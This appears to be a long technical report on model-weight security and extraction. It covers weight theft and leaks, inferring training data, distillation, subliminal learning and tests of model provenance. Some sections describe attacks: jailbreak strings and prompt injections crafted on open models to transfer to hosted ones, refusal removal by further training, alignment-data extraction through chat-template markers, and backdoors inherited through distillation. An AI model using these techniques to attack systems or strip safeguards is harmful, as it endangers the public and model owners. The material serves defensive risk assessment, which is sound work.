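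If the weights are public, an attacker can copy the model by downloading it. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to download at one gigabit per second. Recovering that many weights through an API would take trillions of queries, even if the known methods worked on such a model.

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), an attacker who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The attacker may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

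### The same form with white-box access

The first six rows of this table are the lines of the threat-model form. The last row adds what the owner can do.

| Line | Hosted model, black-box access | Weights in hand, white-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The weights and the abilities they provide | Training data, training recipe, unreleased models, credit for the work |
| Attacker | Anyone who can open or borrow an account | Anyone who can get the file |
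| Goal | Functional equivalence, fidelity or task accuracy | Inferring the data, removing safeguards, preparing attacks on other models, passing the model off as one's own |
| Prior knowledge | Documentation, public base models | The architecture, often a technical report, sometimes the base model too |
| Budget | Queries, distinct prompts, money, time | Storage and chips, with no limit on queries |
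| Access | Text, and perhaps a few log-probabilities | Every weight, logit and gradient, and the ability to change the model |
| Owner's means of control | Query limits, detection, bans, altered outputs | Licence terms, and secrecy about whatever the owner didn't release |

The goals in the third row harm different people. Inferring the training data or hiding where a model came from hurts the owner. Removing safeguards mostly endangers the public, and an attack prepared on an open model may hurt a different company that hosts its own model. An owner who considers only its own losses will therefore underestimate the risk of a release.

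Zhao and colleagues list query monitoring, altered outputs and access control as ways to protect a hosted model, and all three work only while the provider sits between the user and the model. A defence trained into the weights is copied along with them. DOGe, for example, retrains a model so that its text makes poor training material. But an attacker who has the weights can study the defence offline for as long as they like and may be able to train it away. Honest users would also get the altered text.

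### Release, leak and theft

In a release, the owner chooses the version, the date and the licence, and can test the model for dangerous abilities beforehand. It can also hold back part of the work, such as the base model it used to make the released version. But it can't take the release back. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public.

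In a leak, somebody with permission to hold the weights passes them on. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024, an unfamiliar model appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said it was a compressed, watermarked version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer. RAND cites both incidents to support its statement that in at least one case, and "arguably two", one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

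Neither leak required a break-in or an API query, so a company that lends out its weights should worry first about how many people can copy them. Marking each recipient's file differently would at least help the company find out whose copy leaked. After a leak, the owner still has its legal rights, but it can no longer choose who uses the model or finish its safety tests before others use it.

A thief, unlike a leaker, often has a reason to keep the copy private. The owner can then keep selling access, and its query limits still work against everyone else. But one competitor or government has the whole model, and the owner may not know about the theft. RAND writes that most intrusions by the most advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

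RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and seizing a building by military force. The experts estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so a company has to decide which attackers it wants to keep out before it can choose its defenses.

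The list also includes model extraction and distillation, though most of the experts were very uncertain whether these were feasible. Later research has reduced that uncertainty. Distillation can copy a good deal of a model's ability, but nobody has published a way to recover a frontier model's full weights through a text API. An attacker who wants the exact weights would do better to recruit an employee or break into the servers.

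The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and RAND expects a transfer that large to be easier to notice or prevent. RAND also recommends interfaces that let staff use the weights without being able to copy them.

Neither measure protects the knowledge of how to train such a model. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), lists 44 ways to steal that knowledge. Participants said that some of the most valuable techniques are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Stolen weights give the thief one model that is useful immediately, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. For a company that publishes its weights, the 2024 report matters mainly for its unreleased models, but the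 2026 report still applies to the training methods behind the published one.

### What outsiders can infer about the training data

Most releases include the weights and architecture but leave out the training data and the recipe, meaning the order of the training stages, the rules for filtering data, the settings, and the experiments that failed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. For example, the file shows how the layers are laid out, though a failed experiment leaves no obvious trace in it. Researchers have made more progress on inferring the training data than on inferring the recipe.

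Some of it is in the model word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, split passages from books into a 50-token opening and a 50-token continuation. They then calculated how likely the model was to produce the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

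Even if the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts.

An attacker with the weights gets all 50 probabilities from a single pass over the passage. A customer who sees only text would need about 1,000 requests to expect one match at that threshold. *The Great Gatsby* divides into about 27,000 overlapping passages, so checking the whole book takes 27,000 passes with the weights and about 27 million requests without them.

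Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books, and most of the models hadn't memorised most of the books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised the first Harry Potter book so thoroughly that the book's first few words were enough to recover nearly the whole text. Anyone who publishes weights should expect copyright holders to run the same test on them.

Like this method, the one in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) needs a text to check. It trains the model further, rewarding it for completing the candidate text correctly. If the text was in the original training data, the model should become better at completing it than at completing unfamiliar text. Only someone with the weights can do this. The reported score is the chance that the method ranks a real training text above one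 the model never saw, so guessing would give 50%.

On a set of books, the method scored 78.4%, compared with 73.6% for the best method that doesn't change the weights. But the unseen books were all newer than the others, and a method can use differences between old and new text without detecting what the model has memorised. On a Wikipedia test designed to reduce that difference, the score was only 60.6%. Yin and colleagues report 98.4% for reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, but the comparison traces came from Gemini, so the method may have recognised DeepSeek-R1's style more than the individual traces. An outsider can use the method to strengthen a suspicion about a particular text, but not to list what a model was trained on.

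### Rebuilding the data that shaped a model's behaviour

Developers usually train a language model first on an enormous amount of general text, then on a much smaller set of examples that teach it to follow instructions, reason and refuse. The smaller set often distinguishes one company's model from another's, and it is easier to approximate than the general text.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The attacker subtracts one set from the other to see how fine-tuning changed the weights, then searches public text for examples that would change them in the same direction.

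Suppose the training moved two weights by (3, 1). Text A would push them by (2, 1) and text B by (−1, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3×2 + 1×1 = 7 for A and 3×(−1) + 1×2 = −1 for B, so A is the better candidate. The full method builds a set of texts whose combined push points in the direction the training moved the weights.

They tried this on classifiers, choosing 1,000 Wikipedia passages and labelling them with the final model. The gap in the last column is between training on random passages and training on the real data.

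| Task | Random passages | Chosen passages | Real training data | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% | 64% |
| Sorting text into 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% | 41% |
| Judging film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 33% |

They also tested a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that they had trained on web pages. Choosing texts this way reduced perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, close to the 2.0 that the real data gave. But by their own distance measure, the chosen texts were hardly any closer to the real ones than random texts were (1.329 against 1.331). The method had found a usable substitute for the secret data, not the data itself. The substitute may satisfy a competitor, but it wouldn't tell a journalist what data a company used. An owner can block this particular method by not releasing the base model.

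In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) extracted training data using only the finished model. Chat models learn a fixed format that marks where a user's message begins. If the model receives those opening markers with no message after them, it writes a message of its own, followed by an answer, and many of these pairs are very close to its training examples. Hosted services add the format themselves, so an ordinary customer can't do this directly.

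To check the results, Barbero and colleagues used OLMo 2, whose developers had published its training data. A letter-by-letter comparison found almost no matches. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution from the training data almost exactly, apart from the wrong answer options. The letter-by-letter score was 0.70, too low to count as a match, while a comparison of meaning scored 0.99. The researchers conservatively estimate that letter-by-letter comparison misses at least nine tenths of the training data that the model reproduces.

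They then trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared the result with a model trained on the original set, which was about the same size.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
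| Factual questions (PopQA) | 25.3% | 24.9% |
| Truthfulness (TQA) | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| Following instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 59.5% | 59.2% |

The two models look similar, but without the base model's own scores, we can't tell what share of the improvement the extracted data recovered. A base model already has most of its general knowledge and would probably do well on MMLU after training on either dataset. Following instructions depends much more on the later training, and the model trained on extracted data scored 16 points lower on it. Barbero and colleagues also cleaned the extracted examples with Gemini 2.5, which may have improved them.

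The same approach also extracted problems used in reinforcement learning. One model reproduced some of its training problems exactly. A model trained on 57,000 problems extracted from another model did about as well as that model on four mathematics tests.

On this evidence, a company that releases a chat model should assume that competitors can produce a rough equivalent of its later training data for the cost of running the model. The general training text is much safer, apart from passages the model has memorised.

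### Preparing attacks on an open model

An attacker who has the weights can calculate a gradient that shows how small changes to an input would affect the output. That makes it much easier to find an input that causes a mistake or gets past a refusal. If the same input works on a hosted model, the attacker can do nearly all the work where the provider can't see it.

Papernot and others did this in 2017 without any weights to start from. They trained a surrogate on the labels returned by a hosted image classifier, used the surrogate to create misleading images, and found that the hosted classifier got 84% of them wrong. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* cites their work as an example of extraction making another attack possible. Today an attacker may be able to skip the extraction and use a public model as the surrogate.

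In 2023, Zou and others used open-weight models, including Vicuna, to find strings of text that led hosted chatbots to answer requests they would normally refuse. The strings worked far more often on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2. Zou and others suggested this was because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open-weight models and likewise found that similar models tend to share weaknesses.

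Recent results for text are less alarming. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or web page that an AI agent will read. Attacks computed on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, worked about 25 to 36% of the time on related Qwen models, at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

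A larger source model doesn't necessarily help the attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses attacks from a public competition. Of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time. An attack's success against a weakly defended model is apparently a poor predictor of whether it will work on a well-defended one.

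*OTora* (2026) reports more success with a different aim, making an agent waste computing power on needless reasoning. The attack worked 87% of the time on the Llama model it was designed for and 21 to 26% of the time on closed models.

In both *OTora* and the prompt-injection study by Hofer and colleagues, attacks developed by querying the hosted model directly succeeded more often than attacks transferred from an open model. The direct attacks succeeded 30 to 48% of the time in *OTora* and about 5% of the time against GPT-5 in the prompt-injection study. Direct attacks need many queries, so the provider still has a chance to detect them.

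Images are a bigger problem than text. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that pictures altered using other models succeeded 69.2% of the time against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7. One likely reason is that an attacker can follow the gradient by changing a pixel slightly, but can't change a word slightly. A provider whose model accepts images should therefore test it with pictures altered using open models, and not rely on the low figures for text.

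### Removing safeguards

An attacker who has the weights can run the model without the provider's filters and account checks. The model will still tend to refuse harmful requests, but the attacker can weaken that tendency with further training, which usually takes far less data and computing power than the original training.

In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". That is roughly true for a determined attacker, but the refusals still stop a casual user who runs the model unmodified.

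Releasing a model's weights also takes away the developer's chance to respond to misuse later. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model wouldn't see the misuse, and an improved version wouldn't replace the copies people already had.

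The same freedom helps defenders. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

An assessor should compare a planned release with what people can already download. If an equally capable model is public, removing the new one's safeguards gives an attacker little they didn't already have. If the new model is clearly better at something dangerous, the assessor should judge it as though it had no safeguards.

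### When only part of the system is public

Many products combine public weights with something private. For these, the assessor can look at T − S₀, the denominator in the formula for the share of the gap a surrogate closes. T is the hosted model's score, and S₀ is the score of the best model the attacker can already download. The difference is the most an attacker can gain by copying the hosted model's answers, assuming the copy does not outscore the hosted model.

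A law firm might fine-tune an open-weight model on its own documents and offer it through an API. The attacker can download the base model, so only the firm's changes to the weights are secret, and those may be small. A common method called LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, with thin matrices 16 numbers wide, the firm trains 262,144 numbers instead of about 67 million.

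The attacker still can't solve for the unknowns through a text API, even though there are fewer of them, but can train the same base model on the firm's answers. Krishna and colleagues did much the same when they copied a film-review classifier built on BERT, a public model, for $62. Query limits and detection are still useful because the skill and anything the answers reveal about the firm's documents are worth extracting.

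The firm also has to guard a much smaller file. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the added matrices might take up half a gigabyte instead of 140, so a thief could copy them quickly and without moving an unusual amount of data.

Attacks prepared on the base model may or may not work on the fine-tuned version. In *Snare* (2026), the success rate of such attacks fell to zero on versions adapted with LoRA. But the study was testing a defence that those versions probably included, so the firm shouldn't expect the same result from ordinary fine-tuning.

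**A hosted sibling of an open model.** OpenAI publishes gpt-oss and keeps its stronger models on its own servers, and Google does the same with Gemma and Gemini. The attacker wants whatever the hosted model does better than the open one, along with its hidden reasoning. The value of copying those abilities depends on what every public model can do, not just the open sibling. Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If that is right, someone who wants that skill would do better to download K3 than to copy either closed model.

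A company's open-weight model can also make its hosted model easier to attack. The open model may reveal techniques that the company used in both, and attackers can practise on it because the two are similar. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that attacks calculated on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters could also work on a later Qwen model with 8 billion. A company that releases a small model should therefore test its hosted models against attacks developed on the small one.

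DeepSeek and Moonshot sell API access to models whose weights they also publish. Customers pay because running a very large model takes a lot of expensive hardware. If the hosted version is the same as the published one, T − S₀ is zero and there is nothing in the model to extract. Query limits still protect the host's computing capacity.

The host's security team should protect its customers' conversations and anything the host has added that is still private, which may include a system prompt, a collection of documents, a further round of training or an unreleased newer version. Someone who collects millions of answers from such a service may be training a student model, but they could have produced the same answers by running the downloaded weights. Whether they have done anything wrong depends on the licence and the terms of service.

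## Distilling a model whose weights are public

Someone who downloads an open-weight model may still want to distill it, because it is too large for their hardware or because they want its abilities in their own model. A customer of a hosted teacher can train a student only on the text the teacher produces. Someone with the weights can also read the probability of every possible token, compare the two models' internal calculations, have the teacher score text the student wrote, and build the student from the teacher's weights. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the first case black-box distillation and the second white-box distillation in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*.

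### What one token can teach

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens picks one at each step. Identifying that token takes log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a student trained only on the text gets at most about 17 bits per token, and usually far fewer, because much of any text is predictable. The teacher's full list of probabilities contains 99,999 independent numbers, because all 100,000 must sum to 1. At 16 bits each, that is 1.6 million bits, or 200 kilobytes, per token.

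The full list is less than 100,000 times as informative, though. Most of its entries are close to zero, and they don't vary independently because the few thousand numbers in the hidden state determine them all.

The two kinds of data call for different losses. For text, *SODA* (2026) describes the standard one, which is the loss surrogates usually train on: −ln q for each of the teacher's tokens, where q is the probability the student gives that token. If the developer has the teacher's distribution p, the student can instead minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at each position, summed over every token v in the vocabulary:

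KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. If the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "then" 0.3 and "hence" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.50. A student that sees only text gets one draw from the teacher's distribution. Its loss is 1.61 if the draw is "so", 1.20 if it is "then" and 0.69 if it is "hence". Weighted by the teacher's probabilities, these average 1.40, which is the divergence of 0.50 plus 0.90 for the teacher's own uncertainty. The student can't change the 0.90, so on average both losses push it towards the same distribution. The full list of probabilities gives the student information that it could otherwise learn only from many draws, so logits mainly reduce the amount of data it needs and matter less when text is plentiful.

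Storing the teacher's full lists of probabilities for a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would take about 400 terabytes, so developers usually run the teacher during training or keep only the most likely tokens. The teacher and student also need to share all or most of their tokens because, as Chi and colleagues point out, incompatible tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) make it hard to compare probabilities. Matching logits is therefore easiest within one family of models.

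### Building the student from the teacher

A developer can also train the student to reproduce the teacher's hidden states. If the student is narrower than the teacher, training includes a matrix A that converts between the two widths:

L_hidden = ‖A·h_student − h_teacher‖²

NVIDIA's Minitron method, introduced in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), uses this loss only in some cases. It starts by cutting the teacher down:

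1. Run sample text through the model and measure how much each part contributes.
2. Delete the parts that contribute least, which may be whole layers or some of the channels within each layer.
3. Retrain what remains, with the original model as the teacher.

For the third step, NVIDIA recommended matching only the logits, or both logits and hidden states if many layers had been removed. It made an 8-billion-parameter model from a 15-billion-parameter one, using one-fortieth as many training tokens as for its previous 8-billion-parameter model. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), it applied the method to other companies' open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and found that narrowing the layers worked better than removing some of them.

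Mistral has since used a similar method for a whole product line, described in *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026). The company pruned its 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 to 14 billion parameters and retrained the smaller model on the parent's logits. It then pruned the result to 8 billion and repeated the process to reach 3 billion. Training took between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen 3.

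| Test | Parent, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| Mathematics with pictures (MathVista) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 |

Factual recall falls steadily as the model shrinks, but all three students beat the parent on MATH. The choice of teacher may explain part of this pattern. In a separate test with the 3-billion-parameter student, using a version of the teacher already trained to follow instructions improved mathematics considerably but barely improved factual knowledge. The larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3 produced a worse 14-billion-parameter student than Mistral Small 3.1 did during pretraining, though the Medium models were useful teachers in later fine-tuning.

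NVIDIA's newer method produces models of several sizes in one training run. In *Star Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) started with a 30-billion-parameter model and trained 23-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions inside it, each using a subset of the larger model's weights. A small extra network learned which parts each version should keep. The run used 160 billion tokens, which they report is 360 times fewer than pretraining from scratch and 7 times fewer than the best earlier compression method.

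These savings don't count the training of the parent. That is reasonable for someone who downloads the parent, but not for a company that has to train it first. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases in *Small LLMs*. They pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, removed half its parameters and retrained it on another 50 billion. They also trained models of the same shapes from random starting weights. The scores are averages over eight tests.

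| How they shrank the model | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, then 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Narrowing layers | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Setting individual weights to zero (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

Inheriting the parent's weights gives a downloader's model an advantage of about 4 to 6 points. The company that trained the parent got slightly worse results from pruning it by layers or width than from using all 250 billion tokens to train the small model. Zeroing individual weights did slightly better, but it barely speeds up a model on ordinary hardware. The advantage of inherited weights nearly vanished when Xu and colleagues removed about 81% of the parameters.

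Averages over short-answer tests can also hide damage to longer reasoning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined NVIDIA's version of Llama 3.1 8B with half the layers removed, which NVIDIA had retrained on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, the model kept only 49% of the original performance on school word problems and 34% on a programming test. According to the paper, this isn't a clean comparison with its own experiments, because the training data and methods differed.

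Retraining on that scale is cheap. Retraining a 4.5-billion-parameter student on 94 billion tokens, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher running alongside, would cost roughly $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour and 40% of a chip's top speed. An owner who releases a model should therefore expect smaller versions to follow, including some that run on hardware too small for the original.

### Scoring the student's own text

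*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a student trained only on the teacher's text later has to continue its own text, which may already contain an error unlike anything in the training data. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the training text. At each position, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

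The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_v q(v) ln( q(v) / p(v) )

The reverse divergence in the earlier example is 0.59. The largest contribution comes from "hence", to which the student assigns a probability of 0.5 and the teacher only 0.1. In the original direction, it came from "so", to which the student gave too low a probability. The reverse divergence thus mainly penalises the student for assigning high probability to words that are unlikely under the teacher, which suits text generated by the student itself.

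*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes less demanding versions that use only some of the tokens. The least demanding needs only one number from the teacher per position, its log-probability for the token the student picked. Most hosted models don't provide even this, because the API would have to score text the customer submitted. Someone with the weights can get all the scores in one pass over the finished text.

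On-policy distillation saves the most computing power when compared with reinforcement learning, which often gives the student only one score for a whole answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports reproducing a result from Qwen3's developers, in which on-policy distillation matched reinforcement learning on reasoning tests with a fraction of the computing power. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, puts that fraction at about a tenth.

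Developers can also use distillation without a stronger teacher. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the same model is the teacher when given a problem with its correct solution, and the student when given only the problem. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) presents such methods as an option when a better teacher is unavailable or too expensive.

### When the network is worth more than its answers

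Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks when having a trained network makes it cheaper to build a simpler model than having only examples of the network's answers. In the definition, F is a class of source models, such as neural networks, and G is a class of target models, such as decision trees. The distiller receives a source model f from F and n inputs drawn from an unknown distribution. The inputs need no labels, because f can supply them. F is (ε, δ)-distillable into G if, for every f and every distribution, the distiller produces a model g in G such that

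Pr( error(g) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ, where error(g) = Pr( g(x) ≠ f(x) )

The error is one minus the fidelity. In ordinary learning, the learner would get the same inputs with f's labels, but not f.

Boix-Adserà proves that if distillation to any desired accuracy is possible, and the inputs can be numbered one by one (as texts can), then ln(1/δ)/ε inputs, rounded up, are enough, where ε is the allowed error rate and δ is the allowed chance of failure. For 99% agreement with 95% confidence, that is 300 inputs, however large the model. The distiller needs samples only to learn which inputs matter, because it can work out what the model does from the weights. If a set of inputs makes up more than 1% of the distribution, the chance that 300 draws all miss it is less than 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

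The theorem sets no limit on computing time, so it doesn't guarantee a practical method. It is also limited evidence that having the weights helps, because an attacker with unlimited queries could also find out what f does on any input. Another result in the same work does separate query access from access to the network's internals. Recovering a decision tree that a network has implicitly learned is NP-hard in general if the distiller can only query the network. A distiller who can see the network's internal activations can recover the tree in polynomial time if the tree is shallow for its size and each step can be read off as a weighted sum of those activations. Boix-Adserà tested this on networks trained to compute decision trees, so the results don't show how much access to a language model's internals helps.

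### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and others reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, they instructed a teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on the rest. The student often named cats when asked for its favourite animal.

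*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometric explanation of how a student picks up a trait that its teacher acquired through fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning moved two of the teacher's weights by (0.3, 0.1), and training on numbers the teacher generated moves the same weights in the student by (0.1, −0.05). The second weight has moved the wrong way, but the squared distance between student and teacher has fallen from 0.10 to about 0.06. The student has moved towards the teacher as a whole, including whatever made the teacher prefer cats. This argument requires both models to start from the same weights. Cloud and others proved a version of it for that case, and mostly found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

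In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student models have to share, using Pythia models with 160 million parameters. They counted a run as a success if the student preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median increase in those runs |
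|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but it is much weaker without them. In a second model family, OLMo, transfer was again by far the strongest when the teacher and student shared a pretrained model. Sharing only the starting weights helped no more than sharing only the training text.

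All fine-tuned versions of the same Qwen or Llama release belong in the top row. If one developer's version has an unwanted trait and is used to generate training data for another's, removing every mention of the trait from the data may not prevent the second model from acquiring it. A copy of a hosted product built on an open model could acquire the product's unwanted traits in the same way, if the copy starts from the same base model.

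Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they retrained all the weights instead of adding LoRA's thin matrices. It also depended heavily on the prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

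*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) rejects the claim that LoRA causes subliminal learning. With 25,800 number lists, a student trained with rank-1 LoRA named cats 87% of the time, while a fully retrained student did so 3% of the time. But full retraining also passed on the preference when they used far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed the same in Pythia. Feng and colleagues suggest that limiting how freely the weights can change encourages the transfer. Many developers use LoRA to adapt open models cheaply, so the strongest results come from a common setting.

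Choosing a teacher from another model family protects the student less when it trains on the teacher's probabilities. With on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues transferred a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of this transfer was hardly subliminal, because the teacher's probabilities include the probability of the word "bear". In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving animal names out of the loss greatly reduced the transfer, and almost none remained from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a larger one. These experiments covered preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in small models, so they don't establish that dangerous traits spread as easily. A developer who trains on another model's output should still test the student's behaviour and not rely on filtering the data.

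### How much the weights add in practice

In the most direct comparison, logits had no clear advantage over sampled text. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) trained students on either the teacher's sampled text or its full distributions. On average, training on text closed 84.2% of the gap between the untrained student and a model with helpful examples in its prompt, and training on full distributions closed 82.0%.

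Logits can matter more for traits the teacher rarely displays. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Students trained on text alone acquired 77% as much of the backdoor as students trained on the teacher's logits in one Qwen setting, and 49% as much in a Llama setting. Both figures use students that had no teacher as the baseline.

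Text-only methods are also improving. Chi and colleagues trained a second model to distinguish the student's answers from GPT-5-Chat's, and rewarded the student for answers that the second model couldn't tell apart from GPT-5-Chat's. This lets the student learn from its own text without the teacher's probabilities. On a test of chat answers, the method raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student's score from 50.0 to 52.1, while ordinary training on the teacher's text raised it to 50.6. The teacher scored 51.7. But the student was within two points of the teacher before training, so the test can barely distinguish a good copy from a mediocre one.

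On this evidence, logits probably add little for a developer who has plenty of the teacher's text, but more when text is scarce. On-policy scoring mainly saves computing power. The inherited weights matter most to someone who wants a smaller model and can't train it for long. An attacker copying a hosted model gets none of these from the target, but can get good starting weights from any open model. Hiding log-probabilities therefore makes copying somewhat less efficient but doesn't remove the attacker's main advantage.

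## Testing whether one model was derived from another

A developer who prunes, fine-tunes or distills an existing model usually releases the result under a new name, and may not say what it started from. Suppose the owner of model A suspects that a rival built model B on it. The rival may have done one of three things:

- changed A's weights, for example by fine-tuning or pruning
- trained B on text that A generated
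- trained B without using A at all, but on much the same public data

Any of these can make B's answers resemble A's. A rival can also take weights from one model and training text from another. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, started from Qwen and Llama weights and were trained on text generated by R1. An investigator therefore has to trace the weights and the training text separately. The table shows which tests apply to each.

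| Evidence | Access to B | What else the tester needs | What a clear match supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar weights | Weights | A's weights | B shares weights with A |
| Similar internal representations | Weights | A's weights and some test sentences | B probably shares weights with A |
| Planted answers | Queries | Secret questions planted before A's release | B comes from the marked model, or learned its secrets |
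| Training order | Queries, preferably with probabilities | A record of the order of A's training data | B depends on A's training run |
| Inherited watermark | Queries | A secret key, and a mark already in A's text | B learned from A's text |

The signatures in a model's token scores don't help here, because they don't survive further training.

### Comparing two sets of weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models, A and B, started from independent random weights. The p-value is the chance of seeing evidence at least as strong as this if the null hypothesis is true. Models with independent starting weights count as independent even if they were trained on identical data or B was distilled from A's text. A small p-value is therefore evidence that B reused A's weights, but a large one doesn't rule out that B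 was distilled from A.

The obvious way to compare weights is to line up the two files and measure their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. But a rival can defeat this by changing the order of the hidden units. Take a layer with two units:

| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| Unit 2 | (−1, 4) | 5 |

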